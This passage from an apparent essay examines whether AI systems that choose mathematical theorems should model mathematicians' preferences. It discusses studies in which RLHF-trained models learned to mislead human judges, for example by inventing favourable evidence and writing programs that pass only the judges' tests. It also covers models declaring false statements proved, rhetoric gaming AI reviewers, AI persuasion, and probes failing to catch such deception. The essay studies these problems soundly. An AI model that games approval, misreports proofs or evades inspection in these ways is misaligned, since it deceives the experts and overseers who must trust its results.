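Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an ordinary programming error could make a system misuse its information about people. Their toy example is an objective with its sign reversed. If we reversed the fifteen weights, the system would favor shallow theorems with short proofs and fill its disks with statements like "P and P". If we reversed the sign in a system that predicts what mathematicians value, it might look for whatever would waste the most of their time, such as a plausible approach that fails only after years of work.

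They also worry that outsiders could threaten something a system cares about in order to control it. We find this hard to apply to mathematics. It matters more for a system that acts in the world on people's behalf.

Their argument about manipulation carries over more easily. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", because hiding an activity or persuading someone depends on knowing what mistakes people make. The table above has several examples. An honest author who knows that referees skim appendices will move the crucial step into the main text, while a dishonest one will leave it in the appendix. An inspector who found that knowledge in a system would not know which way the system used it. Knowing that good theorems often have deep proofs has no comparable dishonest use.

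Finally, a model of people may contain something that behaves like an agent. To predict what a referee will do, a system might infer what the referee wants and then search for actions that would achieve it. That search is a small goal-directed process, and it could influence the system in ways its builders didn't intend. Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a small amount of risk. They also raise the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person could have experiences of its own, and so could be mistreated. Neither concern applies to a weighted sum of fifteen numbers. We doubt that predicting a referee's verdict requires a model detailed enough to have experiences, though nobody knows how much detail that would take.

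### Better theorems or better advertising

Suppose a laboratory gives a system a reward whenever mathematicians call one of its results important. The system can earn more by finding better theorems, or by making ordinary theorems sound important.

We don't know of an experiment on mathematicians that tests which would happen, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is a close parallel. It reports a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The researchers used RLHF on two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. They then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct. They gave them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and paid them more when they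 were right.

For the passages, the researchers tried one reward that imitated people's ratings of arguments about such passages and another that imitated the general preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. The table shows the effect of training on the judges.

| | Passages, specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs judges approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
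| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Instead, the question-answering model learned to select or invent favourable evidence. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that judges usually tested a program on two or three simple inputs. The trained model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed the judges' own tests. Its programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

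Nobody told these models to mislead anyone or described the judges to them. They learned from the reward alone what people fail to check. So a builder who trains a system on mathematicians' approval may create a practical model of mathematicians' weaknesses without intending to model mathematicians.

The models were small and are now old, and the judges, though experienced in reading or programming, had only minutes for each output. A mathematician who spends a month on a paper is harder to fool. However, Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because each question had a correct answer to compare with the judges' opinions. Nobody has a set of correct answers about which mathematics is important, so the same failure would be harder to notice there.

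### What a proof assistant settles

Lean would prevent one kind of advertising, claiming a theorem without a valid proof. Language models have done this. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes university-level problems that mistakenly ask for a proof of a false statement. OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to disprove one such statement, but didn't notice and declared it proved. On another problem, GPT-5 Pro recognised the error and then "proved" a different false statement. An expert marker gave each attempt 0.25. *QEDBENCH* calls the second kind of failure "agreeable sycophant", but we can't tell from a wrong proof whether the model was trying to please or made a mistake. Lean would reject the proof in both cases.

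But Lean doesn't check the introduction. Someone could define "universe" in Lean to mean a set with seven elements, correctly prove that every universe is finite, and announce to the newspapers that the universe is finite. A reader who looked up the definition would see the trick, but in a development with thousands of new definitions, few readers would look up all of them. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, whether it matters, or who deserves the credit. A certificate may even make the introduction more persuasive, because readers may extend their confidence in the proof to the claims around it.

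### How to tell them apart

One method is to change how a theorem is described while keeping the theorem the same. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) applies this idea to scientific papers. The researchers rewrote anonymous manuscripts to vary six features of the writing, such as how strongly a paper claims to be new, while preserving the scientific content. When five AI reviewers scored the versions, the framing of evidence and of claims to novelty made the largest difference. In a similar experiment, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model reviewers consistently reward confident wording.

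These results are a problem for anyone who uses a language-model judge to choose theorems, though they don't show that mathematicians would respond in the same way. A laboratory could run the same test on people by showing half of the experts the system's own account of a theorem and the other half a plain account by somebody else. Suppose that before training, both halves give the system's theorems an average of 5 out of 10, and that after training, the theorems average 8 with the system's account and 5.5 with the plain one. Then half a point of the three-point gain comes from better theorems, and 2.5 points come from the writing. If the plain accounts had scored 7.5, most of the gain would have come from the theorems.

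We can't call all of the 2.5 points advertising, since a good explanation may help an expert see real merit. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* makes the same allowance for clarity. The test can also miss advertising, because a system might choose a theorem whose bare statement makes it sound more important than it is. The experts would need time to work with the theorem to notice this.

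This suggests a slower test of a result, based on whether other people manage to use it. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews what outsiders had established about the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Other researchers had already independently reused the method of proof from one result. For another result, they had confirmed that a conjecture of Alain Connes is false, but had not independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family of examples. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend building confidence from several sources, including formal checks, reconstruction by people, independent use, and a public record where people can correct mistakes in both the proofs and the reviews.

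Independent use is hard to fake, because the later proof fails unless the earlier theorem supplies a step it needs. It is better evidence than citation, which authors often use to persuade readers that a problem matters. But some of the follow-up work on OpenAI's results disclosed substantial help from AI, and reuse by a similar model is not very independent. A system that understood fashions in mathematics could also start one, and mathematicians would then use its results because others were.

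### How persuasive AI systems are

The best evidence that AI can persuade people comes from outside mathematics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The shift below is relative to people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

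| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics with their colleagues and had three weeks' notice. About eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser.

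The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

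The participants were members of the public taking online surveys, not mathematicians, and none of the conversations were about mathematics. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), and a specialist judging a theorem knows far more about it than a well-informed voter knows about a policy. The specialist can also take weeks and check the proof in Lean. So the study gives no reason to expect AI to persuade experts to accept false theorems.

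Hackenburg's study is more relevant to opinions about importance, which are like policy questions in that no procedure settles them. An AI system could list forty possible applications after a theorem, each of which would take an expert a day to assess. Readers may well be impressed by the list without checking it, as the study's participants seem to have been. We think this is plausible, but someone would have to test it on mathematicians.

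The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that asking the same experts again a year later could be another way to separate a theorem's value from the persuasiveness of its presentation. By then, enthusiasm that came from a good introduction should have faded, and a useful theorem will have had time to prove useful. But a year is long enough for first impressions to decide which students work on what, and who gets a grant.

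### Garrabrant and Shah on watching a system think

In 2021 Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding them had changed to a concern about whether anyone inspecting a system could tell what it was doing. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system was reasoning about people to manipulate them or for legitimate purposes. We could therefore enforce a rule against thinking about people at all, but not one against thinking about them with bad intentions.

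Garrabrant imagined that inspectors would check for something like mutual information between a system and human behaviour. He didn't mean the textbook quantity, and he suspected that nobody had yet invented the right concept.

Whether builders ask a system to please mathematicians matters a good deal if the system chooses its own mathematics. If an auditor finds that part of a mathematics-only system predicts referees' reactions, something has gone wrong, and the auditor can report it. If the builders asked the system to please mathematicians, the auditor would expect to find such a part, and finding it would not show whether the system was using it honestly.

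The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some support to Garrabrant's pessimism. They tried a probe that had earlier detected deliberately sabotaged outputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. It did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead judges as a side effect of ordinary training. This was one probe on small models, so the result doesn't show that the task is impossible.

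Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He claimed that how much a system models humans depends mainly on its task, and much less on who provides the feedback. A physics system has little need to understand people, even if people train it, but a marketing system has to understand them. Garrabrant replied that people who supervise a system's reasoning, as well as its answers, put a great deal of information about themselves into the feedback. Shah agreed that only feedback on results can be almost independent of people. He guessed that supervising the process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up, but might add only 1% in a marketing system.

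On this view, proving a given theorem is about as far from marketing as a task can be, because Lean's feedback on a proof would be the same if there were no people left to read it. Choosing which theorems to prove is somewhat closer to marketing if the system's reward is mathematicians' opinion of its results, because the feedback then comes from people. A reward such as learning progress would not bring the task closer to marketing.

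If people don't supervise a system's process by showing it how to reason, it has to discover methods for itself, perhaps through something like evolution, and these may be too alien for anyone to follow. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real danger but considered it different in kind from manipulation. He wasn't sure which danger was greater, and he wanted people to explore both approaches because he was satisfied with neither. Shah thought that approaches with human oversight were far more likely to succeed.

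We think this drawback is smaller in mathematics than in almost any other field, because people can check a proof without knowing how the AI found it. They can't check a design for a transport system that way. But checking a proof shows only that the proof is correct, and the AI may have been doing other things as well.

Shah also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people. He accepted that ignorance would probably make a system safer while it was only somewhat more capable than we are. But a much more capable system with its own goals would have a reason to acquire resources, and therefore to learn about the people who control them, and it might learn quickly. Mathematics can also teach a system some of what it would learn from studying people. When a listener asked about decision theory, which studies how any agent should choose, Garrabrant found reasoning about agents in general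 less frightening than reasoning about humans, but still frightening. Game theory is a branch of mathematics, and a system that explored it freely could learn when bluffing works without knowing anything about humans.

### Whether knowing mathematicians' taste gives a system any power

One could object that this overstates the importance of taste. Even if a system knew exactly which theorems every mathematician would love, that knowledge would give it no influence over a bank clerk and little over a mathematician, who may love a theorem without giving away any passwords.

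We think the objection succeeds for the statistical profile. The patterns Gangloff could predict in mathematicians' choices were mostly common to all of them and mostly about the structure of theorems, and fitting weights to individuals added almost nothing. Knowing that someone likes deep proofs would be of little use for blackmailing them.

The objection is weaker against the fuller model, because much of that model isn't about taste. People who aren't mathematicians also get tired, trust confident writing and defer to reputations. Pure mathematicians, at least, rated a proof more highly when Inglis and Aberdein told them it came from a celebrated book. Such knowledge would be useful to a system dealing with anybody. Even if it worked only on mathematicians, it would still matter, because they are the people we would ask to audit the system's mathematics.

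Another objection is that the strongest provers already know about people, so giving them a taste in theorems would add little to that knowledge. This seems right to us. The safety argument for excluding taste therefore applies to a strong mathematics-only system, if anyone builds one, but hardly applies to existing provers.

But the problem also depends on the reward, which affects how a system uses what it knows. The models that Wen and colleagues trained had already learned from human text, and judges still accepted many more of their wrong answers after training on approval. A general language model whose only reward comes from Lean knows a lot about people but gains nothing in training by using that knowledge on them. If the reward comes from mathematicians' praise, the same model can gain by using it. A laboratory that can't remove a model's knowledge of people can still decide what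 to reward.

Kumar and Garrabrant recommend that builders decide early whether to use human models. They argue that if modelling people is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all. We think this leaves out a reasonable middle course in mathematics. A fifteen-weight profile is a poor model of mathematicians, which is much of the reason it is safe to use. But a laboratory whose system chose dull theorems would be tempted to improve the model, first with a language-model judge and then with ratings from the experts it hoped to impress. Each step would probably give better theorems for a while, but would also make the experts' approval a little less informative.
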